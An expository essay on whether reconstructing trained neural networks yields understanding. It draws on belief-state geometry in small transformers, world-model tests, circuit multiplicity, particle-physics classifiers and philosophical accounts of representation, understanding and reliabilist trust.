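| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
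|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every sequence of tokens leads to a point, and together the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

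The transformer received only tokens as input, and its activity at the final layer is a list of 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best reproduced the three probabilities. Plotting the results showed the fractal, even when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

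The researchers used a second process to test whether the network represents more than predicting the next token requires. This process produces two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and starts again. An observer working out where in this cycle the sequence is can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. No single layer contained this structure, and the researchers found it only by combining the activity of all the layers.

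This match is much richer than one between next-token predictions, but it is not a strong isomorphism because it covers only a small part of the network's activity. Shai and colleagues had not tested whether the network uses the beliefs. They also knew the hidden Markov model from the start, and they point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences. At best, then, the activity reveals the smallest of these models.

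#### How attention computes the beliefs

An ideal observer updates its previous belief with each new token. The attention mechanism in a transformer instead adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once, using weights that can't be negative. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out that, for Mess3, attention can start from the long-run probabilities of the states and add a separate correction for each token. If x is the probability of moving to a particular other state, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back in the sequence.

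For one of their networks, x was 0.15 and each state produced its own token 60% of the time, so the factor was 0.55. After the tokens A and B, the sum of corrections gives 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13 for the three states, while the exact beliefs are 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17.

The trained network behaved as this calculation predicts. Its attention weights shrank at the expected rate and hardly depended on which tokens appeared. Just after the attention step, its activity formed a fractal that matched the sums of corrections rather than the exact beliefs. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, then bent this fractal into the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues do not fully explain that last step.

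Their theory also predicts that a single attention head (one set of attention weights) will fail when x is greater than 1/3. The factor is then negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign, which one head cannot produce. Networks with one head did perform worse in these cases. In networks with two heads, one head produced the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. This seems to be the best evidence of understanding in the belief-state work, because the researchers predicted both what would make a network fail and what would fix it.

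#### Shorter descriptions than expected

A network that tracks several hidden processes at once could have to represent a very large joint distribution. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five hidden processes into a single token, so the network received only arbitrary labels, 432 in all. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity.

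Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information as long as the processes are independent given the tokens. Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the five beliefs depend on one another. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training and added more only later, even though this made their predictions worse in the meantime. If large language models have the same tendency, they may be easier to break into separately understandable parts than their size suggests. So far the evidence comes from data that the researchers built out of five parts.

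A short description of a network may use a kind of mathematics that the reader did not expect. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on a process that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, although a model with a single quantum bit can. The networks ran on ordinary computers, but a linear readout of their activity reproduced the states of the quantum model. Anyone who tried to extract a finite hidden Markov model from these networks would get only an approximation, and would need more and more states to make it more accurate.

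#### From beliefs to transition probabilities

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tried to recover the hidden Markov model itself. X trained small transformers on sequences from models with four hidden states and six symbols, sorted each network's activity into four clusters, and counted the moves from cluster to cluster, as one would count rainy and dry nights. X used the known states to decide which cluster stood for which state. The results show how far the recovered transition probabilities were from the true ones, with zero for a perfect match:

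| How well the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

All the trained networks predicted almost as well as an ideal observer. But when the symbols revealed little about the state, the recovered model was about as bad as one from shuffled labels. When the symbols revealed a lot, an untrained network did nearly as well as a trained one, presumably because the latest symbol almost identifies the state and even random weights preserve that information. Only the middle case is therefore evidence of what the networks had learned. Riechers and colleagues, however, found much larger errors for untrained networks on their processes, so how much a successful readout shows about learning depends on the process.

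#### Whether the network uses the beliefs

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used the original Mess3 network to test a question the 2024 experiment had left open. They changed the network's activity along the directions that ordinary linear regression had found, so that the readout moved from one belief to another, and checked whether the next-token predictions changed to match. The predictions hardly changed.

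They trace the failure to the way regression assigns weights. For each independent direction in the network's activity,

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance along the direction + penalty)

and ordinary regression has no penalty. Suppose that activity along one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the belief of 0.5, while another direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the readout points almost entirely along a direction in which hardly anything happens. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights become about 0.50 and 0.10.

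Emneby and colleagues then chose the penalty that made steering work best. This reduced the error of the steered predictions by a factor of about 110, but the readout's own error became about 40 times as large, and the picture of the triangle was visibly distorted.

The 2024 result holds in a weaker form. The triangle is distorted but still recognisable, so the network apparently uses something close to belief states. But the near-perfect picture depended on activity that barely affects the network's predictions, and nobody could have discovered this by inspecting the picture or testing it on new data.

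#### Belief states in language models

Dai and colleagues gave sequences from 75 hidden Markov models to 12 pre-trained language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The language models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer when the sequences were long enough. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the model they studied most closely, the researchers could read off the belief states almost perfectly.

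Dai and colleagues also transplanted activity from one sequence to another to see which quantities affected the predictions. Of the methods they compared, the one that best explained the effects makes predictions from a weighted combination of the last few symbols and adjusts the weights as the sequence goes on. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the beliefs were just as easy to read, but transplanting them did not change the predictions as expected. They conclude that language models approximate ideal inference using a short window of recent symbols.

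The results from Dai and colleagues may conflict less with the work on Mess3 than they appear to. If a token's influence shrinks by a factor of 0.55 at each step, less than 1% of it remains after eight steps, so tracking beliefs and weighing the last eight tokens lead to nearly the same predictions. With a factor of 0.9, 43% remains after eight steps. Dai and colleagues found that the window method did best in that case too, so they seem to have found a real difference between these language models and an ideal observer.

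Natural text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden variables. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A smaller transformer trained on this text partly learned the variable. A linear readout of its activity predicted the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an observer who knew everything about the process. But the R² was still 0.41 for a transformer trained on text in which the directions changed without following the ring, so most of the score came from recognising the eight directions and little from learning how the variable moves.

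In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief triangles and similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on real text. Of 13 candidates, five passed a test of whether a position in the shape predicts the next token better than any single component does. Only one of the five also scored well when Levinson used it to steer the model. It seemed to separate first, second and third person, but a classifier could not reliably recognise text from one of its corners. Its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for a randomly assembled group of components. Levinson reasonably calls the evidence preliminary.

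### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that a theory of ideal prediction does not predict what a network will do with sequences outside its training data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed how badly networks can go wrong on such sequences in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The models nearly always chose legal turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained many streets that do not exist.

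Their tests use the same idea as Angluin's method. Two routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. A model trained on random walks through the city scored 100% on one such test when the researchers compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared longer continuations.

Researchers tested two models that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The model trained on artificially generated games had recovered the structure of the game, but the one trained on championship games had not. When the researchers replaced a chosen move with a different legal one, the first model still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship model failed immediately. This is probably because good players reach only a small share of the legal positions, so championship games contain less information about the rules.

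In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately. They then gave it a few examples of a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extend these examples in a Newtonian way, but it predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law. The paper reports that the laws recovered across many solar systems "bear no resemblance to Newton's law". In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

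The outcome depends partly on how researchers design the network. According to *From Kepler to Newton*, which follows up this work, a transformer can learn a Newtonian model if it predicts positions as continuous numbers, learns to correct for noise, and relies only on the recent past. If it can also use the more distant past, it fits the parameters of an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did. Both networks contain something a physicist can read, but they can predict the same orbit in different ways, one by computing forces and the other by fitting ellipses. A readable reconstruction of one would therefore be wrong about the other, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

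### Whether an explanation is the only one

To explain part of a large network, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of its components that is enough to produce some behaviour, and then work out what each component does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether this method leads to a single explanation. They trained small networks on logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits for the same behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit.

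The exclusive-or network that computes y = h₁ − 2h₂ illustrates how this happens. We can interpret h₁ as a count or as a truth value, with anything above zero meaning "at least one input is 1". With the truth-value interpretation, the output means "at least one but not both". The arithmetical and logical interpretations both fit all four input combinations.

Larger networks have the same problem, though perhaps not always. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests on pre-trained language models from three families. The researchers tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical demonstration would present as the explanation of an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

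A circuit analysis also depends on choices the analyst has to make. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven of them and concludes that the evidence does not survive reasonable changes. This would be a problem if a company gave such an explanation to a regulator, because another competent analyst could have submitted a different one.

Circuits also account for only a small part of what a language model does. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described one of the best-known circuits in detail, but it explains a single behaviour, which is how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and accounts for 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

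In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a more automated method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, responded to individual prompts. They reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the successes have in common

A larger network is not always harder to understand. The modular addition network has more than 220,000 weights, about twice as many as the seven-layer digit classifier that Goldfeder and colleagues copied, yet people understand how the addition network works and not how the classifier does. Understanding the addition network did require a short description of it, which consists of five frequencies and a few identities. Nobody has found a comparably short account of how a network recognises a handwritten 7, and there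 may not be one.

A task can have a short description that a network trained on it does not use. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but the transformer predicted orbits without learning it. A researcher can extract a short description only if the network's own computation has one, and that seems to depend on the training data and the architecture.

Knowing the truth in advance helped researchers decide what to look for and whether they had found it. X could measure the errors in the recovered transition probabilities only because X had written the true ones, and Vafa and colleagues could recognise a false map because they had a real one. Levinson had no such reference for checking the candidate from Gemma. Researchers may therefore mostly recover what they already know. The modular addition result is some evidence against this, because Nanda and colleagues knew the answers to the sums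 but had to study the network to learn how it calculated them.

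## What a recovered model says about the world

People understood addition long before anyone studied how a network does it, but scientists who train networks on data from nature usually hope the network has found something they don't yet know about the target system. Even if they recover everything the network computes, they may still not understand why the system behaves as it does.

Physics had a case like this well before machine learning. Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, and in 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the visible ones:

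wavelength = 364.5 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4)

Setting n = 3 gives 656 nanometres, a red line, and n = 4 gives 486, a blue-green one. Balmer's formula fits the measurements closely and is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at these wavelengths. Niels Bohr offered a first explanation only in 1913, when he proposed that the atom's electron can have only certain energies. Boge and Grünke think that a successful network can likewise leave scientists ignorant of the underlying mechanism. They call this ignorance model-opacity.

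### A classifier for particle collisions

Boge and Grünke's main example comes from particle physics. In *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) trained networks to detect a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′, in simulated proton collisions. The Z′ decays into an electron and a positron. Ordinary collisions can produce the same pair through a photon, so the networks had to tell the two processes apart using only the pair's energies and momenta.

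Physicists already know a good way to do this. They combine the energies E and momenta p into the invariant mass m, in units where the speed of light is 1:

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

For pairs from a Z′, m clusters around the Z′'s own mass, 1,000 GeV in the simulation, but it has no such peak for pairs from a photon. One particle's energy is not enough to determine m. If the two particles in a pair fly off in opposite directions, energies of 500 and 500 GeV give an m of 1,000 GeV, and so do energies of 800 and 312.5 GeV.

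To test whether only the mass mattered, Chang and colleagues removed it from the data, a procedure they call planing. They sorted the events into bins by mass, then weighted each event by one divided by the number of events of its kind in its bin. If a bin contains 500 Z′ events and 10 photon events, their weights are 1/500 and 1/10, so each kind has a total weight of 1 in that bin. Both kinds then have the same flat distribution of masses, so mass no longer helps to separate them. They then trained new networks on the weighted data.

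The scores below show how often a network ranked a randomly chosen Z′ event above a randomly chosen photon event, so 0.5 is chance:

| Information available | No hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Energies and momenta | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| Energies, momenta and mass | 0.939 | 0.989 |
| Energies and momenta, with mass planed away | 0.506 | 0.494 |

Giving the deep network the mass barely improved its score, so it had apparently extracted the same information by itself. Even with the mass, the simple network scored lower than the deep one. The last row rules out the explanation that the deep network had found some further clue. The simple network probably fell short because it can only apply a single cut-off, such as "above 900 GeV", while the Z′ events lie in a band with photon events on both sides.

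In a second version of the simulation, the Z′ interacted only with particles of one handedness, a property related to the direction of their spin. The simple network still scored 0.627 after the researchers had planed away the mass, so the data still contained other useful information. They looked at plots of other familiar quantities and noticed a difference in rapidity, a measure of motion along the beam, between the electron and the positron. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with the simple network's output. When they planed away both the mass and the rapidity difference, the deep network's score fell to 0.532.

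These results are good evidence about the data. In the first version, mass contains practically all the information that separates the two processes, so any classifier that performs nearly as well as possible must rank events almost entirely by mass. The results are weaker evidence about how the original network works, because the researchers trained new networks for each test. Planing away m², or any other one-to-one function of m, would have had the same effect, so the test can't show that the network calculates the mass itself. Chang and colleagues make a similar point with a smaller example, a network trained to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The network learns a roughly circular boundary but can't identify the shape as a circle.

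The method also depends on knowing what to remove. Chang and colleagues had put the Z′ into the simulation themselves, and they knew from theory that mass was the only difference in the first version. Someone without that knowledge would have to try many candidates and train new networks for each. With 1,000 candidate quantities, there are 499,500 pairs to test. Chang and colleagues suggest searching systematically through quantities that are the same for all observers, however they move. This could well turn up new variables, but only ones that combine things somebody thought to include.

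Physicists' lists may leave things out. In a 2014 study that Boge and Grünke discuss, researchers used neural networks to look for signs of a heavier relative of the Higgs boson. Deep networks given basic measurements did better than shallow networks given both those measurements and the physicists' composite quantities, such as reconstructed masses. Deep networks given only the composite quantities did worse. The basic measurements therefore contained useful information that the composite quantities lacked, but no one could tell from the networks' success what it was.

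### Why Laplace's demon might fail

Boge and Grünke's version of Laplace's demon could follow every step of a network's computation, so it would have a perfect reconstruction. They suspect that it might still be unable to identify the mechanism in the world, because no algorithm seems to lead there from the network's output. Planing narrows down the possible explanations within an existing framework, such as quantum field theory, but it doesn't produce a model.

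They connect this to the philosopher Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, so they probably haven't thought of all the serious candidates today either. A classifier trained on simulations learns how probable the data are under a hypothesis that someone wrote into the simulation. If it flags something unexpected at a future collider, physicists will have a pattern without a hypothesis to explain it.

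Whether the demon fails depends on what it knows. Laplace's original demon would know the mechanism, since nothing in nature was hidden from it. Boge and Grünke's weaker demon knows only the algorithm and its inputs, so failure is hard to avoid. It could list every short model that fits the data, but it would need new experiments to choose among them. Someone who sees only the outputs of the two linear systems that both gave 1, 2, 5, 14 is in the same position.

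This suggests that model-opacity results from limited data and limited imagination, which may not be permanent. Physicists explained Balmer's formula after 28 years. Boge and Grünke suspect that model-opacity is fundamental, but they concede that a creature able to think of every possible theory would overcome it. They also accept that it is much older than machine learning. In their view, the new problem is that we can't ask a network about the physical intuitions behind its discovery, as we could ask a human scientist. Language models now produce answers to such questions, but someone would have to check that the answers describe what the model actually did.

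### What labels contribute

The mathematics of a reconstruction made of probability tables does not depend on what its variables are called, as renaming the variables in Pearl's pavement diagram showed. The reconstruction seems to be about the world because its variables have names. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth points out that Pearl's diagram would equally fit a different story, in which the season affects someone's bedroom temperature and exercise, both affect their sleep, and sleep affects how much they get done the next day. Similarly, the four numbers in the table for rain and wet pavements could describe late trains and missed connections.

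Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean working out what its internal variables correspond to in the world. We are no better at doing this for a node labelled "tree" than for a neural network unit that seems to respond to trees. Someone has to check the correspondence in both cases, and the label's only effect may be to make us forget to check.

One reader of the post replied that size matters as well. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the probabilistic model more interpretable. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either. Another reader thought that flexible probabilistic models would usually need about as many parameters as networks do, except where people already understand the process well enough to simplify it, or where the data are too noisy to support a more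 detailed model.

The first reply seems right for small models. There are 120 ways to assign five names to the five variables in Pearl's diagram. A reader who knows the names and how pavements get wet could use the arrows to narrow these to two, because only rain and the sprinkler have interchangeable positions. Nobody could do this for a billion variables, and even with five, the reader must already know how pavements get wet.

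Wentworth's argument is less convincing for variables that people have measured. If a column of data is labeled "rain" because someone read a rain gauge every morning, the label records where the numbers came from. A distribution over a network's inputs and outputs keeps these labels when we extract it. Hidden variables have no such record, which is why the attempt to recover transition probabilities from small transformers used the known hidden states to name the clusters. A good fit is therefore not enough to identify the hidden variables in a reconstruction.

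### Evidence that links a model to its target

Sullivan also thinks a model's connection to the world has to come from outside the model. She uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence for that connection, and regards it as a much bigger obstacle than opacity.

Her main example is a model of segregated neighbourhoods by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of counter occupy a board with some empty squares. If more than 70% of a counter's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. Counters therefore stay put even when they are in a minority, up to that limit, yet the board ends up segregated. Schelling could run the model with coins, so nothing about it is opaque. Even so, it showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. To claim that they do so in real cities, researchers needed evidence about what people there want,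 and they obtained some limited evidence in the early 1990s. If racist institutions had caused all the segregation, the model would have explained none of it, even though it would have been just as easy to follow.

Schelling's model is good evidence that transparency isn't enough. Sullivan argues that it isn't necessary either, because scientists routinely ignore the details of how their programs work. A program can compute 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by computing 6! and multiplying by 7, or by keeping a running product. Someone who uses the result in a climate model doesn't need to know which. She thinks much of what we don't know about networks is similarly harmless.

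Critics reply that people who use a factorial program know which function it computes, but people who use a network don't. They also doubt that we can judge a network's link to the world without knowing which features it uses, because it might predict well for the wrong reasons.

A medical example supports both sides. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that had learned from pneumonia patients' records the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. As Sullivan would expect, people had to know how hospitals treat asthma to understand the rule, but they knew what to check only because they could read it. A neural network trained on the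 same records was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

According to Beisbart, to understand why something happened, a person needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and they must accept it, be able to draw inferences from it, and be justified in accepting it. Someone who extracted readable equations from a weather network might gain a candidate explanation and the ability to reason with it. They would still need evidence about the atmosphere to tell whether the explanation is correct and to be justified in accepting it.

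### Whether networks represent their targets

Some philosophers doubt that a network's inner parts represent the target system. In 2022 Florian Boge distinguished opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. According to Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), Boge also argued that a network's parts lack the conceptual content we would need to draw conclusions about the world from them. If Boge is right, even with a complete account of those parts we would learn only about the network.

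Duede takes a middle position. A network as a whole represents its target, because its inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, such as a player's height and points per game. It is less certain whether the network's internal parts represent anything. In a simple linear formula, nearly every term has a meaning. A lattice gas, which physicists once used to model fluids, reproduces large-scale patterns of flow by advancing in discrete time steps on a flat grid, but real fluids have no such grid. Duede thinks we should treat networks like the lattice gas, because we have no general reason to believe that their hidden units correspond to parts of the target.

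One argument for a closer correspondence is that each layer builds more abstract concepts from simpler ones in the previous layer. Duede answers that this would at most make each layer a representation of the previous layer, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a picture of the painting. The comparison only partly supports Duede, since we can often count the trees in such a photograph. Duede accepts that information can survive several steps, but denies that this is guaranteed. Researchers can test whether it survives in a particular network, as they did when they found approximate belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov models.

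Sullivan has since argued that networks represent their targets in the way that highly idealised toy models like Schelling's do. On this view, a model must come with an interpretation that lets people draw true conclusions about its target, but it doesn't have to resemble the target. For example, we can learn as much about a face from a photographic negative as from the print, provided we know how to reverse the tones.

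Kieval objects that scientists who use networks usually supply no such interpretation. People who use Schelling's board say that the counters stand for residents and the empty squares for vacant houses, and then reason about residents by watching the counters. People who use an off-the-shelf network infer something about the world from its output, without interpreting anything in between. Some philosophers would count even this as representation, but Kieval worries that the word would then mean almost nothing.

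This objection has less force against a reconstruction, because its explicit parts give people something to interpret. But Kieval warns that methods for looking inside networks have the wrong aim. They can show that a network uses some feature of the data, but that alone does not give people a model they can use to reason about the world. Someone with a reconstruction would still have to justify each inference from its parts to the phenomenon being modeled.

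Kieval proposes that a network can represent its target if scientists build relevant theory into its architecture. One example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design uses the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Kieval thinks well-chosen constraints give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that the network has learned real structure. The follow-up to the orbit experiment lends this some support, since changes to the network's design determined whether it computed forces or fitted ellipses.

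Constraints differ in how much evidence they provide that a network has captured why proteins fold as they do. The triangle inequality excludes impossible shapes, but it provides little such evidence because it holds for any three points in space, not just those in a protein. More specific theory would provide better evidence, but the more theory scientists put in, the less of what they later recover will be new to them.

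### Black holes and simulated data

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* examines these questions in a field where nobody can visit the target. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, and in 2019 it produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. Many different images would fit its sparse data, so algorithms have to fill in the gaps. Astronomers want to use machine learning for this because they collect data faster than they can analyse them.

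The paper argues that scientists can sometimes trust an opaque method without knowing how it works. In a project with archive images from the Hubble Space Telescope, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails left by passing asteroids. Researchers trained a classifier on these trails and used it to identify 2,487 possible new ones, of which they confirmed 1,701. Experts could check the images themselves, so it hardly mattered how the classifier worked. More generally, the paper recommends using varied training data, keeping track of possible biases, and testing a method first where the answers are known. Where they are unknown, the method's results should agree with those of independent methods. This strongly supports Sullivan's emphasis on outside evidence, at least for judging whether an output is reliable. However, knowing that a streak is an asteroid trail requires much less than explaining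 a phenomenon.

According to the paper, the most worrying opacity is in physicists' own simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. None of the standard simulations satisfied all 11 observational constraints. Two satisfied the other nine when researchers set aside the two constraints on how much the source varies. Six less conventional simulations satisfied all the constraints at first, but each failed at least one when researchers ran it for longer. Nobody yet knows whether the physics, a measurement or a numerical error is to blame.

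Every variable in these simulations has a physical name, and people chose every equation. A reconstruction of a network could be fully readable and still leave scientists in the same position, with a model that partly works and no way to tell which part is wrong.

These problems also affect the networks and other learning methods that astronomers train on simulations. One method, PRIMO, learned what black holes look like from 30,720 simulated snapshots and used this to produce a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The simulations fit that black hole better than they fit Sagittarius A*, so their flaws may have little effect on the M87 image. In cosmology, researchers trained networks on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter the universe contains. The networks were accurate to within about 10% using data on a single galaxy, but those trained on one family of simulations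 failed on galaxies from another. An exact reconstruction of such a network might show which features of the simulated galaxies it relied on, but astronomers would need observations to find out whether real galaxies have them.

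## Whether a correct reconstruction yields understanding

An exact reconstruction of a network may not be enough for people to understand the world, but it might let them understand the network. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as understanding, and philosophers have proposed several tests for that.

### Tests for understanding

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks think an oracle that always predicted correctly but gave no idea of how it did so would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how predictions come about. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, uses the criterion de Regt developed from this idea. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can tell that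 heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Whether a theory meets this criterion depends on people's skills, so the same reconstruction could be intelligible to a mathematician but not to a doctor.

Other philosophers emphasise what-if questions. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* adopts the working hypothesis that a model provides understanding when it captures how its target would have differed under other conditions. For Alison Hills, whose account Beisbart discusses, understanding requires a person to follow an explanation, put it in their own words, and work out what would happen if the facts were slightly different. Someone who understands the modular addition network called the Clock can, for instance, work out which wrong answers would score almost as well as the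 right one if the network used only one of its five frequencies.

Johannes Lenhard contrasts this kind of insight with pragmatic control. In one of his examples, physicists simulated pulling a nickel tip away from a gold surface and were surprised to see the gold stretch into a thin wire. Nobody could follow how the wire resulted from the forces on thousands of atoms, but the physicists could vary the simulation and learn how the material behaves. People can become familiar with a trained network in the same way, by trying many inputs until they can guess the outputs.

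Such a person might meet de Regt's criterion for understanding the network, if it is read loosely, since they anticipate the network's behaviour without calculating. Beisbart accepts that this is a kind of understanding of the network, but he doubts that it lets the person understand why the predicted events happen, because they have no explanation to draw their inferences from. They may also not know how the network arrives at its outputs. The feeling of understanding is not enough either, since people have had it about explanations that explained very little.

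### The argument in premises

The argument that a correct reconstruction can leave its reader no wiser is about insight into how a network works. It has four premises:

1. To understand how a system works, a person needs an account of it that they can survey.
2. A reconstruction that is strongly isomorphic to a system has as many states as the system.
3. The networks that people most want to understand are too large to survey, and they need not factor into small parts.
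4. A reconstruction that is only weakly isomorphic to a system can be small enough to survey, but it leaves open how the system works.

So a correct reconstruction does not by itself ensure that anyone understands the system.

A correct reconstruction can produce understanding, but it does not guarantee it. People understand the Clock, but refuting this conclusion would require every correct reconstruction to produce understanding. A copied file of weights matches the original perfectly, yet its owner learns nothing from it that they could not have learned from the original.

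This makes the conclusion hard to deny but rather weak. The premises matter more because they are supposed to explain why reconstructions fail, and they would be less interesting if they applied only to copied files. Premise 2 follows from the definition of a one-to-one match, although a better notation can sometimes make the same states easier to describe. The other three premises are more open to dispute.

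### Understanding part of a system

Premise 1 seems too demanding, because people understand many things they cannot survey. A mechanic understands how a car works even though he cannot take in every part at once. Likewise, someone who has studied the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John" understands something about the model, even though most of its attention heads are outside the circuit.

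But in these cases the person surveys something smaller, such as the 26 heads in the circuit. We can therefore weaken the premise to say that understanding a part or aspect of a system requires a surveyable account of only that part or aspect. This version allows understanding to build up piece by piece, which is probably what most interpretability researchers hope for. It helps less where the behaviour depends on how the pieces combine. Someone who knew everything about each pair of variables in the exclusive-or example would still miss the rule.

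A more radical objection is that people can understand a system without any explicit account of it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, because their brain has picked up regularities in how balls fly. Freeborn counts this as tacit understanding. If so, premise 1 is false of understanding in general. It still seems true of understanding how a system works, because a person can catch balls without knowing why they follow a curve. And if tacit understanding were enough, people could get it by using the network, and the reconstruction would be unnecessary.

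### Trust without understanding

Some philosophers think people worry too much about understanding these systems, because trusting them does not require it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that nobody can survey a large simulation but argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which, having made a good cup today, will probably make another tomorrow.

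For Durán and Formanek, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They describe four grounds for thinking that it does:

- Verification and validation: scientists check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit measurements.
- Robustness analysis: several different models agree on a result, which suggests that it does not come from a quirk of one of them.
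- Track record: similar simulations have succeeded or failed in the past.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the simulation, although Durán and Formanek consider this a weak ground by itself.

Goldman does not require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and require reasons to think that each ground is reliable. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

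Durán later extended the view from simulations to algorithms more broadly, where it faces an objection from Humphreys. Suppose a face-matching program used by police is right 99,999 times out of 100,000, and its one error places an innocent person at a crime scene. The error barely changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough that we should stop calling the program reliable.

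*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that such errors occur when the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Tests of a face-matching program on uncovered faces were inadequate evidence that it would be reliable when everyone wore masks. In 2016, two researchers announced a network that they said could recognise criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán thinks they relied on the wrong kind of evidence, because high accuracy on photographs could not make up for the lack of any scientific account of criminality. The prescription-monitoring system NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. Nobody had considered this possibility when judging the system's reliability.

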